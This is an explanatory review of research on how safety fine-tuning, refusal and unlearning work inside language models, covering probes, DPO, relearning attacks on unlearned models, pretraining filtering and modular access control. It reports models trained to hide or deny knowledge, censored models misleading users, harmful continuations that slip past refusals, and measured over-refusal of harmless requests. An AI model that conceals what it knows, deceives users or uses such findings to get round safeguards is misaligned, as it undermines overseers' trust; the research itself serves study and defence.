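It is hard to tell how fine-tuning changed a model's abilities without knowing what they were beforehand. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, avoided this problem by giving small networks artificial tasks. They built some networks with Tracr, a tool that turns a program into a network's weights, and trained others on strings of letters generated by a formal grammar.

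In the main task, a network first learned to count how often certain letters appeared in a string. In the most revealing version, it practiced almost entirely on the letter "a". Fine-tuning then taught it to count "b" instead, using strings in which "b" appeared exactly once more than "a". The network could get the right answer by learning to count "b", or by still counting "a" and adding one. The researchers call a small change like the second a wrapper, because the old ability remains underneath.

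The researchers looked for wrappers in three ways. First, they searched for neurons whose removal would help with the original task, and found that deleting only 5 to 15 could restore the network's ability to count "a" and make it worse at its new task. Second, they trained probes, which could still read the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned network's activations. Third, they retrained the network on its original task to see how quickly the ability returned. It took about 3,000 steps in this version of the experiment, and between 100 and 1,000 when pretraining had also included plenty of practice on "b". A comparison network pretrained to count "b", which had to learn to count "a" from scratch, took 4,500 steps, and those steps had to be larger.

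A test with simple English stories gave similar results. Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. According to an automatic classifier, 12% of the stories from one of these models still had a twist, the same share as from a control model that had not been trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the share rose to 56% for the first model and 31% for the control. After 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from very few stories. However, the probes also indicated that the models trained to leave twists out still represented them.

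These tests provide complementary evidence about standing abilities. Pruning shows that a small change was blocking the ability, but only after a search for neurons whose removal would restore it. Probing can't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Fast relearning shows that the network is close to regaining its old ability, but not where the remaining difference lies.

The experiments also fine-tuned with small steps, which for the counting tasks were 10 or 100 times smaller than in pretraining. With larger steps and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning did change which letters a network attended to. Fine-tuning therefore often produces a wrapper, but not always. None of these tasks involved refusing a request.

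### Separating safe requests from unsafe ones

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same approach to refusal. Its artificial instructions combined an operation with something to perform it on, because whether a request is harmful depends on both. For example, a request to design a bomb is unsafe, but requests to design a bicycle or recount the history of bombs are safe. Small networks learned to carry out the safe instructions and to answer unsafe ones with a single "null" token, representing a refusal.

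The researchers then averaged the activations for safe inputs, $\mu_S$, and for unsafe ones, $\mu_U$. For an input with activations $a$, they calculated

$$\tau = \lVert a-\mu_U\rVert - \lVert a-\mu_S\rVert$$

which is positive when the input lies closer to the safe average. Safety training drew the inputs into two clusters, especially in the deeper layers, and training methods that made the networks safer pushed the clusters further apart. Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models showed similar clusters.

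The weights changed little, and the change was selective. It had a large effect on the activations of unsafe inputs and almost none on those of safe inputs. To test whether it caused the refusals, the researchers added the change back in different amounts:

$$W_\alpha = W + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

where $W$ holds the weights before safety training and $\Delta W$ is the difference that training made. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1 the clusters separated, and values above 1 could make a weakly trained network safer still while preserving its performance on safe inputs.

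A small change to the weights can therefore alter the hidden computation well before the reply begins, which a comparison of output tokens would miss. But the change helps only if the network treats the input as unsafe. Inputs that got past the safety training had activations close to those of safe requests, and $\Delta W$ hardly affected them. The Llama results are harder to attribute to safety training than those from the artificial networks, because the chat models also had other training that their base models did not.

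### Small changes to very many neurons

The wrapper experiments found an old ability blocked by a handful of neurons. Lee and colleagues (2024) gave a similar account of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. For a preferred text $y^+$ and a rejected text $y^-$, DPO minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

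where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more likely, relative to the original model, and the rejected text less likely. Lee and colleagues had used pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, and concluded that DPO reduces toxicity by quietening a few "toxic neurons".

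Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this explanation on four models. Each neuron in a multi-layer perceptron adds a fixed vector to the activations, multiplied by how active the neuron is. The researchers trained a probe for toxic text and selected the 256 neurons whose vectors pointed most closely in the probe's direction. Then, in the original model, they set only those neurons to their average activity after DPO and measured the toxicity of the output on a scale from 0 to 1. If the earlier explanation were complete, this should have produced most of DPO's effect.

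| Model | Original model | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | Four larger groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The share was largest in GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues had studied, which may have made their explanation seem stronger than it was.

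DPO changed the activity of neurons throughout the network. Afterwards, slightly more than half the neurons in each model contributed less to toxicity, and the rest contributed more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether a neuron's list pointed towards toxicity or away from it and whether its activity had been positive or negative. Changing all four groups reproduced roughly all of DPO's effect. In GPT-2 and Mistral, it reduced toxicity more than DPO did, presumably because it left out the neurons whose contribution to toxicity DPO had increased.

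This training barely changed the list of numbers that each neuron adds, and the neurons that promote toxic text were still there afterward. The reduction in toxic text came from small shifts in activity across the network, so removing a few neurons would not undo it, unlike the wrapper in the counting task. The study concerns offensive language, and refusal may work differently.

### Recognising harm and refusing

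Chat models refuse nearly all harmful requests and answer nearly all harmless ones, so the refusal direction, which is the average difference in activations between the two groups, could reflect recognition of harm, readiness to refuse, or both. The distinction matters because training could change how a model responds to harmful requests without changing its ability to recognize them.

Models seem able to detect harmful prompts before refusal training. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) trained probes on five Mamba base models, which do not use the attention layers found in most language models. The probes distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. On prompts with closely matched wording, a probe given only surface features scored 0.54, near chance.

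Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in chat models. According to *Minionese*, they took the harmfulness direction from a token in the user's instruction and the refusal direction from a token after it. By intervening on each direction, they showed that a model can internally treat a request as harmful even when it does not refuse.

Several 2026 papers support the separation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a weak signal of harm in the middle layers of a multilingual model, while the change in activations that accompanied a refusal grew towards the late layers. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) that never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value.

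*SafeDepth* (2026) tested 200 harmful prompts on a model that can skip layers to save computation. For 62 of them, a probe at layer 20 identified the prompt as harmful, but the model still wrote a harmful answer. In individual cases, skipping one later layer turned a refusal into compliance, even though a probe at layer 16 had already strongly identified the prompt as harmful.

*Knowing without Acting* (2026) disabled the attention components that carry the refusal signal, then pushed the activations very hard towards recognising harm. The push did not make the models refuse more often. Recognising harm apparently cannot trigger refusal without those components, but in an intact network it may well trigger refusal through them.

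Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) withdrew a claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, after its analysis showed that needless refusals had exaggerated the gap between the refusal and harm directions. Probes can also detect vocabulary rather than the model's judgement of harm. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a probe for ten categories of harm reached an AUROC of 0.903 at the network's first block, against 0.937 at the best block. Since the first block has done little processing, the probe there may have relied largely on words in the request.

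What refusal depends on also differs between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal depended on harm in two and on moral content more broadly in a third, but could not determine what it depended on in the fourth. Only one of the two harm results came from a causal test. The evidence best fits the description of recognition and refusal as "partially distinct" in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026). In the long conversations that paper studied, harm generally stayed easier to read from the activations than anything related to refusal.

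If detecting harm and refusing are partly distinct, training that only makes refusals more likely can leave a model that detects harm and helps anyway. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) offers an example that doesn't rely on probes. When users supplied harmful material as part of an innocent task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always produced a harmful response. When told to check the material first, it produced one 27.7% of the time. The other models improved too, so all of them had some ability to recognise harm that they didn't use by default.

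Even models built to detect harm can have this problem. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) tested guard models, which flag unsafe behaviour by other AI systems. The guard models' verdicts did not reliably separate unsafe uses of tools from safe ones, but probes on their activations ranked the unsafe use above the safe one up to 94% of the time. A developer could use such a probe as an additional safeguard, or try to strengthen the connection between recognising harm and refusing. *HARC* (2026) takes the second approach and trains the harmfulness and refusal directions to work together.

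Recognising that a procedure is hazardous is also different from knowing how to carry it out, and *DANGERLENS* (2026) treats the two as separate parts of the computation behind a safe reply. It takes further tests to show whether a model still knows how to carry out the procedure after refusal training.

### Refusing without recognising harm

Models can also refuse without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models harmful requests and harmless ones on similar themes, first in plain text and then in an unusual format. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. In the unusual format, it refused 99% of both. A test that used only harmful requests would have recorded the rise from 92% to 99% as an improvement.

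The same researchers followed a model through three stages of published training: imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning. In the unusual format, its refusal rate on harmful requests showed no clear change, going from 99% to 94%. But the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests grew from 20 to 46 percentage points. The later stages made the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which could not be seen from its refusal rate on harmful requests alone. This is evidence about behaviour, and the researchers withdrew their attempt to explain it with probes.

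### What happens during a harmful reply

Refusal training may act mainly on the opening tokens, but Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that a model that has started a harmful reply can still identify the harm if something prompts it to. They inserted the assistant header, a short run of tokens that normally marks the start of the model's turn, partway through replies. Probes on the activations at the inserted tokens separated harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy in several families of models.

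Inserting the header also increased refusals. After 100 tokens of harmful text, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, refused to continue less than 25% of the time. With the header inserted, it refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. This did not change the weights, so the model must already have had the ability to stop.

It is less clear that the model maintains an assessment of harm while it writes. Probes at the last token the model had written did much worse, and harmful and harmless cases became harder to tell apart there as the reply grew longer. The header may cause the network to assess the text so far afresh, in which case the model would retain the ability to assess harm but not the assessment itself. Asking the model directly has a similar limitation. *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) showed reasoning models their own reasoning from cases where they had produced harmful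 content. The models flagged the risk in 44.79% to 100% of cases, but the request for an audit may have prompted the judgement.

*Any-Depth Alignment* also tested how far into a harmful reply Qi and colleagues' remedy, training a model to break off such replies, still works. After 500 tokens of harmful text, a Gemma model trained this way refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test, while the ordinary version almost never did. The training had taught the model more than to open with a refusal, but its effect weakened when the harmful text was much longer than in Qi and colleagues' examples.

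### Spreading the change beyond the opening

Other training data can also change more than the first few tokens. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset of requests that sound dangerous but are not, with responses that reason about context. Each response distinguishes the safe and unsafe meanings of the request, answers the safe one, and explains what would be risky. The researchers fine-tuned base models on 1,300 of these examples mixed with 12,000 ordinary ones. Llama-3-8B then gave an acceptable reply to 98.8% of such requests, compared with 57.4% for a version trained without the new examples, and was at least as safe on harmful requests.

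The team repeated the token-by-token comparison with the base models. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the KL divergence stayed high after the first five tokens, well above that of the official chat versions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it was highest at the start but also stayed above the official version's later on. The researchers interpret this as deeper alignment and report that the models resisted attempts to get around their safeguards at least as well as before.

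However, they measured the divergence on 1,000 refusals, while Qi and colleagues used harmful answers. A model that has learned to discuss both meanings of a request will assign a low probability to every token of a plain refusal, simply because it would have written something else. The official models also differ from the new ones in much more than these examples. The result is good evidence that the training changed whole replies, but weaker evidence that it changed how the models judge harm.

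In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that a short stretch of text can determine the rest of a reply, and try to use this. Their models first write an assessment of what the user wants, then a decision such as "REFUSE" or "COMPLY", and then the reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model if its decision in the last turn matches the known nature of the conversation, provided it also writes a reply.

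Llama-3.1-8B initially averaged 59.9% safe replies across five sets of long, manipulative conversations. Instructions to use the new format, in which the model writes an assessment before its reply, raised the average to 66.3%, and training raised it to 90.4%. When the researchers compared the model before and after training, with the same instructions both times, the two versions differed throughout the assessment, most near the decision, and less and less during the reply. Training had mainly changed what the model wrote before its reply, which is in effect a short chain of thought.

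The decision had a strong causal effect on the reply's safety. Overwriting it could make the reply safer or less safe, and leaving it out of the format did more damage than any other change the team tried. Even before training, the model always gave a safe reply when "REFUSE" was written into its decision, just as the Llama-2 base model usually refused after an apology. The model needed to learn when to write "REFUSE" more than what to do afterwards.

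The team also tried masking the reply and training only on the assessment and decision, the reverse of the masking that protects a chain of thought. This made the model safer still, but it refused more harmless requests. Excessive refusal was already the method's main drawback. The standard version refused 20.4% of one set of harmless requests, up from 10.0% for the original model, so part of the safety gain probably came from refusing more readily rather than from judging harm better.

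## Does dangerous knowledge survive when a model learns to decline?

Refusal training gives a model the same score for declining whether or not it still knows the answer. We would therefore expect the knowledge to survive, and much of it does in the models researchers have checked. Developers can try to train the knowledge out of a finished model, but this has proved harder than early test scores suggested. They can also try to prevent a model from learning it.

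### Why a wrong answer proves little

When a model fails to name the year the World Health Organization was founded, an ordinary test records a missed question, whatever the reason. The model may be declining to give a year it could easily state. It may have the year in its weights but fail to retrieve it for this question. Or it may not have the year at all.

Multiple-choice tests don't help much in telling whether a model has lost knowledge or only learned to withhold it. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, but so does a model that knows the answers and has learned to choose at random. A score well below chance is evidence of knowledge, because a model that always picks the wrong year when given two must have some information about the right one. High scores can mislead too. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing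 the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge used as a harmless stand-in for weapons expertise.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured storage and retrieval separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, in models not trained to hide them. To test storage, they showed a model the original passage up to the fact, then had it finish the sentence or answer a question. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers on either task were right. It counted as known if the model passed the same threshold on each of four questions asked without the passage. Two of the four asked for the fact in reverse. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and a reversed one which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

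GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of the facts. When models wrote a chain of thought, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. A test that switches off the chain of thought can therefore underestimate how much a model has stored.

### Facts that models withhold

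The censored Qwen3 models described earlier retain many facts that they leave out of their answers. Casademunt and colleagues put together 90 questions on censored topics, with more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. Over ten responses per question, the smaller of their two models stated 26% of the facts before the fine-tuning on general honesty examples and 73% afterward. The examples contained none of the facts, so the model must already have had them.

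The models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a censored model its own response as if another model had written it, it judged the response's accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model did. Probes trained on unrelated material detected the smaller model's false responses about as well as the model itself did, and the larger model's less well. The researchers had trained the probes on the same statements placed after an instruction to be accurate and after an instruction to be inaccurate. The probes may therefore detect that the model is misleading the user without revealing which fact it has left out.

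A model can also use a fact while denying that it knows it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained a model to give answers suited to a female user and to deny knowing the user's gender. The training examples never stated the gender, so the model had to infer it. On new questions whose right answer depended on gender, it did about as well as a model that had been told the gender.

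The researchers then looked at the model's activations while it denied this knowledge. They used the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would produce if the network stopped there, and found strong signals related to the female gender. They chose the published examples for clarity, so the examples don't show how often such signals appear. But in three kinds of secret-keeping model, methods that read activations did consistently help a second model guess the secret, although methods that worked only with text helped more.

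Information that a model withholds from its answer sometimes appears in its chain of thought. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's chains with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics and found more of the relevant keywords in the chain in nearly every case. This is modest evidence, because the keywords were related to the prompt, so a chain that only restated the question would contain many of them. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that when a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused a sensitive request, it often ended its chain immediately, leaving no reasoning to read.

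### Training knowledge out of a model

Unlearning is training meant to remove a specific body of knowledge from a model and leave the rest alone. Developers need a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which stands for everything else. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, write the usual objective as

$$L(\theta) = \ell_f(\theta) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

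where $\ell_f$ falls as the model forgets, $\ell_r$ falls as it keeps its other abilities, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them.

The simplest choice for $\ell_f$ is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so that training lowers the probability of the right answer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead. For text in the forget set it uses

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2$$

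where $h_\theta(x)$ is the activations at a chosen layer, $u$ is a random list of numbers, and $c$ sets its size. The later layers then receive something close to noise when the topic comes up. For the retain set, RMU penalises any change from the original activations.

Developers used to judge these methods mainly by the model's answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter definition. Let $Y$ be the true answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether an organisation was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer only if

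$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights should not be predictably different if the true year had been the other one. A model that has merely learned to avoid the right year fails this test.

Nobody can calculate that quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining. They split a set of unrelated facts into five parts and applied unlearning to all five. They then retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. The date of one event does not reveal the date of another, so if accuracy on the fifth part recovers, the model must have kept those facts through unlearning.

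They compared the unlearned model with the original, giving both the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth part}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the fifth part}}$$

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, provided the unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. RMU and the reversed loss had both sharply reduced accuracy on these facts before the retraining. Training on wrong answers had reduced it less, so its high recovery rate is less surprising. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. In one test on historical dates, RMU lowered accuracy to 25% on facts the model was supposed to keep, but retraining still brought back much of what the model was supposed to forget.

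The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU again failed, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%. That is close to complete removal, because correct guesses count towards the rate. If the original model scores 90%, a model that guesses among four options has a recovery rate of 28%. Deeb and Roger suspect that the birthdays were easier to remove because fine-tuning had added them only superficially. Testing an unlearning method on facts taught this way may therefore overstate how well the method works.

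To check the test, the researchers gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays. It scored at most 31.2%, so learning some birthdays did little to reveal the others. But a low recovery rate doesn't prove that a method removed the facts, because if the method hid each one in a different part of the network, retraining on some might not bring back the rest. The test also needs facts that reveal nothing about one another, so it is unsuitable for skills such as programming.

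### Do newer methods do better?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers kept finding that training could restore what unlearning had supposedly removed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. It argues that models are not organised in a way that lets developers remove a single capability after training, and cites the wrapper experiments, in which fine-tuning made only a small change and left an old ability intact.

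Training a model to match the behaviour of one that lacks an unwanted capability may not remove that capability, even if the match is perfect. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that models trained this way still kept the capability in latent form. Distillation, or training another network to imitate the resulting model, removed it. The new network learns from the first model's behaviour and does not inherit the weights that store the latent capability.

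Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, have the most encouraging results for changing an existing model. They repeated Deeb and Roger's test on a Llama model with eight billion weights. The table compares RMU with a combination of three newer techniques, including one of their own.

| Facts to remove | Original accuracy | After RMU | After RMU and retraining | After the combination | After the combination and retraining |
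|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Historical dates | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

RMU and the combination look similar before retraining, but afterwards RMU has lost most of its effect while the combination has kept most of its own. The combination also did less damage to general knowledge. On a broad test, the original model scored 65.1%, the models treated with the combination scored between 63.8% and 64.7%, and those treated with RMU scored between 45.5% and 56.8%.

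Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by which activations each method changes. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Older methods mostly changed the high-variance directions, which many different texts share, so practice on some of the facts easily reverses the change for all of them. In a simplified analysis, the share of the change that retraining reverses along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ is about

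$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

where $T$ is the amount of retraining and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. Retraining that reverses 99% of the change along the first will reverse only about 4.5% along the second. The new technique therefore removes the high-variance directions from the unlearning objective, so that training acts mainly on the others.

This looks like real progress, but the result depends on the settings. When the researchers removed two directions in the biology test, rather than the eight used for the table, accuracy after retraining was 36.7%. They also tested mainly one kind of recovery, and they warn developers not to treat unlearning as a complete guarantee of safety.

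### When the answer goes but the chain of thought remains

Reasoning models can also reveal information in their chains of thought. Wang and colleagues applied the unlearning method RMU to reasoning models and tested them on questions about hazardous topics. The unlearning worked when judged by final answers. But another model reviewed one model's chains of thought and found that 19.7% contained relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right answer. Some of these chains may not be leaks, because general knowledge can be enough to rule out an option. Still, if a model discusses the right answer and then gives a different one, it has not simply forgotten the right answer.

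Forcing the model to skip its chain of thought, or penalising words such as "wait", did not reliably solve the problem. RMU also made the models noticeably worse at mathematics and science. Another method, which treats the forget set as text to avoid, reduced one model's score to zero on all three reasoning tests.

RMU changed activations directly in these experiments, so the failure isn't limited to training on words. *R-TOFU* (2025) shows the same problem when the training does target words. Unlearning only the final answer suppressed the answer but left much of the information in the chain of thought. In one scenario, unlearning only the chain worked best for both the chain and the answer. According to the paper, this is because the model needs the intermediate steps to reconstruct the answer. More recent work has a broader goal, and *REDaCT* (2026) defines unlearning for reasoning models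 as removing the information's influence from both the chain of thought and the answer.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Developers don't have to remove dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology related to weapons out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their filter keeps any document with fewer than two terms from a list, which covers more than 90% of the data. A small language model then screens the rest for documents to remove. A stricter version skips the language model and removes every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the pretraining data.

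The filtered models scored close to chance on biology questions without answer options to compare, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles the activations that harmful text produces. It quickly stopped working even when the retraining used ordinary encyclopedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models.

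Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The larger drawback is that developers have to choose what to remove before they train, and may have to pretrain again if they make a mistake. Filtering also removes useful biology with the dangerous kind. Some filters remove less. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy above chance on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, so it kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

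Filtering also removes facts without removing the ability to reason about them. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about the removed subject. A model that can search the web could therefore recover much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the supplied passages, so the two methods complement each other. None of the defences held when the researchers combined retraining with supplied passages.

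### Putting the knowledge in removable parts

Some people, such as vaccine researchers, have good reasons to use dangerous knowledge. A developer could train a separate filtered model for each group of users, but pretraining several large models is very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method for getting a similar result from a single model. The company AE Studio developed it in collaboration with Anthropic.

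GRAM adds small modules to each multi-layer perceptron in the network, one for every sensitive subject. The output of the enlarged layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main part of the layer, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is a switch that is 1 or 0. When the model reads a virology paper in pretraining, the main part and the virology module both help to predict the next word. The update always changes the virology module but changes the rest of the network only some of the time. Most of what is specific to virology therefore ends up in the module, and setting its switch to 0 takes that knowledge away.

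The researchers compared each model with an ordinary model trained on all the data. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Even a model that has never seen a subject scores well above zero, because general knowledge of language helps. In a test on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics whose modules were on, and separately filtered models averaged 0.96. On one topic that both were supposed to lack, GRAM scored 0.61 and a filtered model scored 0.65.

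Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million weights on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM again came close to filtering, and used a fifth of the training computation for five versions of the model. Its four modules can be combined in sixteen ways, each of which would need its own training run with filtering. GRAM also worked better when the researchers removed the labels from half the data. It scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, while filtering scored 0.85 because unlabelled documents on those subjects stayed in the training data.

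With its modules off, the model resisted retraining about as well as filtered models did, while retraining undid most of the effect of an unlearning method called MaxEnt. But the researchers retrained on only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect retraining on more data to restore some of the knowledge. The complete model still contains all the knowledge, so the protection depends on who can turn the modules on, unless the developer deletes them before releasing the weights.

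GRAM's results held in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, all far smaller than the leading models. On removed subjects, larger models fell further behind the ordinary model but still did better than smaller ones. Nobody yet knows how later training, including refusal training, would affect the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products and is not sure it ever will.

### Recoverable knowledge may be idle

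If retraining brings a fact back, the old weights contained the information, but this does not show that the model used it in any of its answers before retraining, because retraining changes the weights.

Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, even though other methods can still recover the knowledge. The facts seem to remain in the weights without reaching the activations in a form that a simple probe can read. Calderon and colleagues found that ordinary models had also stored facts they could not recall, even with a chain of thought. Such facts may well play no part in the models' reasoning about relevant questions.

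The model that hid its user's gender is the opposite case. Its advice depended on the user's gender, which is evidence that it used information it denied having. Chains of thought that leak information are also evidence of use, because the information has at least entered the written reasoning, even if it doesn't affect the final answer.

A developer worried about misuse may not care about this difference if outsiders can retrain the model, because retraining can bring idle knowledge back into use. To find out whether an unlearned model still reasons with a fact, researchers would have to give it problems that require the fact as an unstated step, without retraining it first. They would also need to give the same problems to a model that never learned the fact, such as one pretrained on filtered data, to see how many it can solve by guessing.

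## Do reasoning models decide to refuse by thinking it over?

An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse a request before it starts its reply. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so it can work out what the user wants and whether an answer could do harm. If it does this well, it should refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Two studies of open models appear to disagree about whether reasoning models decide this way. One predicted refusals from activations at the very start of the chain, and the other found that the chain often determines whether the model refuses.

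### Predicting a refusal from the first token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful requests, from benchmarks designed to get past safeguards, and 6,750 harmless requests that sound risky. Each model answered each request once, and four classifiers labeled whether the model had refused, using only its final answer. The researchers then trained a probe to predict that label from the model's activations at the first token of the chain of thought.

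The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful or harmless. Its balanced accuracy was between 76% and 88%. A second probe, given only the text of the first token, scored about 0.5 for three of the models and 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B, so the text of the first token reveals little about what the model will do.

That comparison rules out the opening word as the explanation, but not the wording of the request. Models refuse some topics and phrasings far more often than others, so a classifier that read only the request might also predict many of the refusals. Mendi and Bent made that kind of comparison for the decision to speak or stay silent, and before training, their early probe barely beat a classifier that saw only the text. Ri and colleagues placed probes at 20 points along the request and found a weak signal that rose sharply near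 the end. This would fit a judgement the model forms after reading the whole request, but a record of the request's wording would also be most complete there.

Information that a probe reads reliably may not control what the model does. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes on versions of an Olmo model as they added long numbers. The probes could read the carried digits. But when Dalton altered the activations to switch a carry on or off, two methods tested on 64 pairs of problems produced the expected new answer in at most 12.5% of cases. Ri and colleagues did not test whether altering the first-token activations changes refusals, so their probe shows that refusals are predictable at that point but not that the model has already decided.

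### How settled is the outcome after a fifth of the chain?

To find out what the rest of the chain contributes, Ri and colleagues had each model write eight chains of thought per request. They cut every chain at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, kept the full version as well, and had the model write eight final answers from each. If $q$ is the share of refusals among the eight answers, their measure, continuation variance, is

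$$V = \mathbb{E}[\,4q(1-q)\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chains. If four of the eight answers are refusals, the value is $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$. If seven are, it is 0.44, and if all eight agree, it is 0. Fair coin tosses would average 0.875, a little below 1 because eight tosses often split unevenly.

The average was already below 0.2 in every model at 20% of the chain's length, and it fell further as the chains got longer. Ri and colleagues conclude that a model mostly follows the course set in its opening and rarely revises it.

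The average could be that low even if some of the shortened chains left the decision open. If a fifth of them made refusal and compliance equally likely and the rest fully determined the outcome, the average would be about 0.18. Some models' averages were also limited because their decisions varied little. Qwen3-8B refused only 6.0% of the harmless requests in the main test set, so its average for those requests couldn't exceed 0.23, whatever the chains contained. The result is more informative for Phi-4-Reasoning, which complied with 47.3% of the harmful requests and refused 38.5% of the harmless ones.

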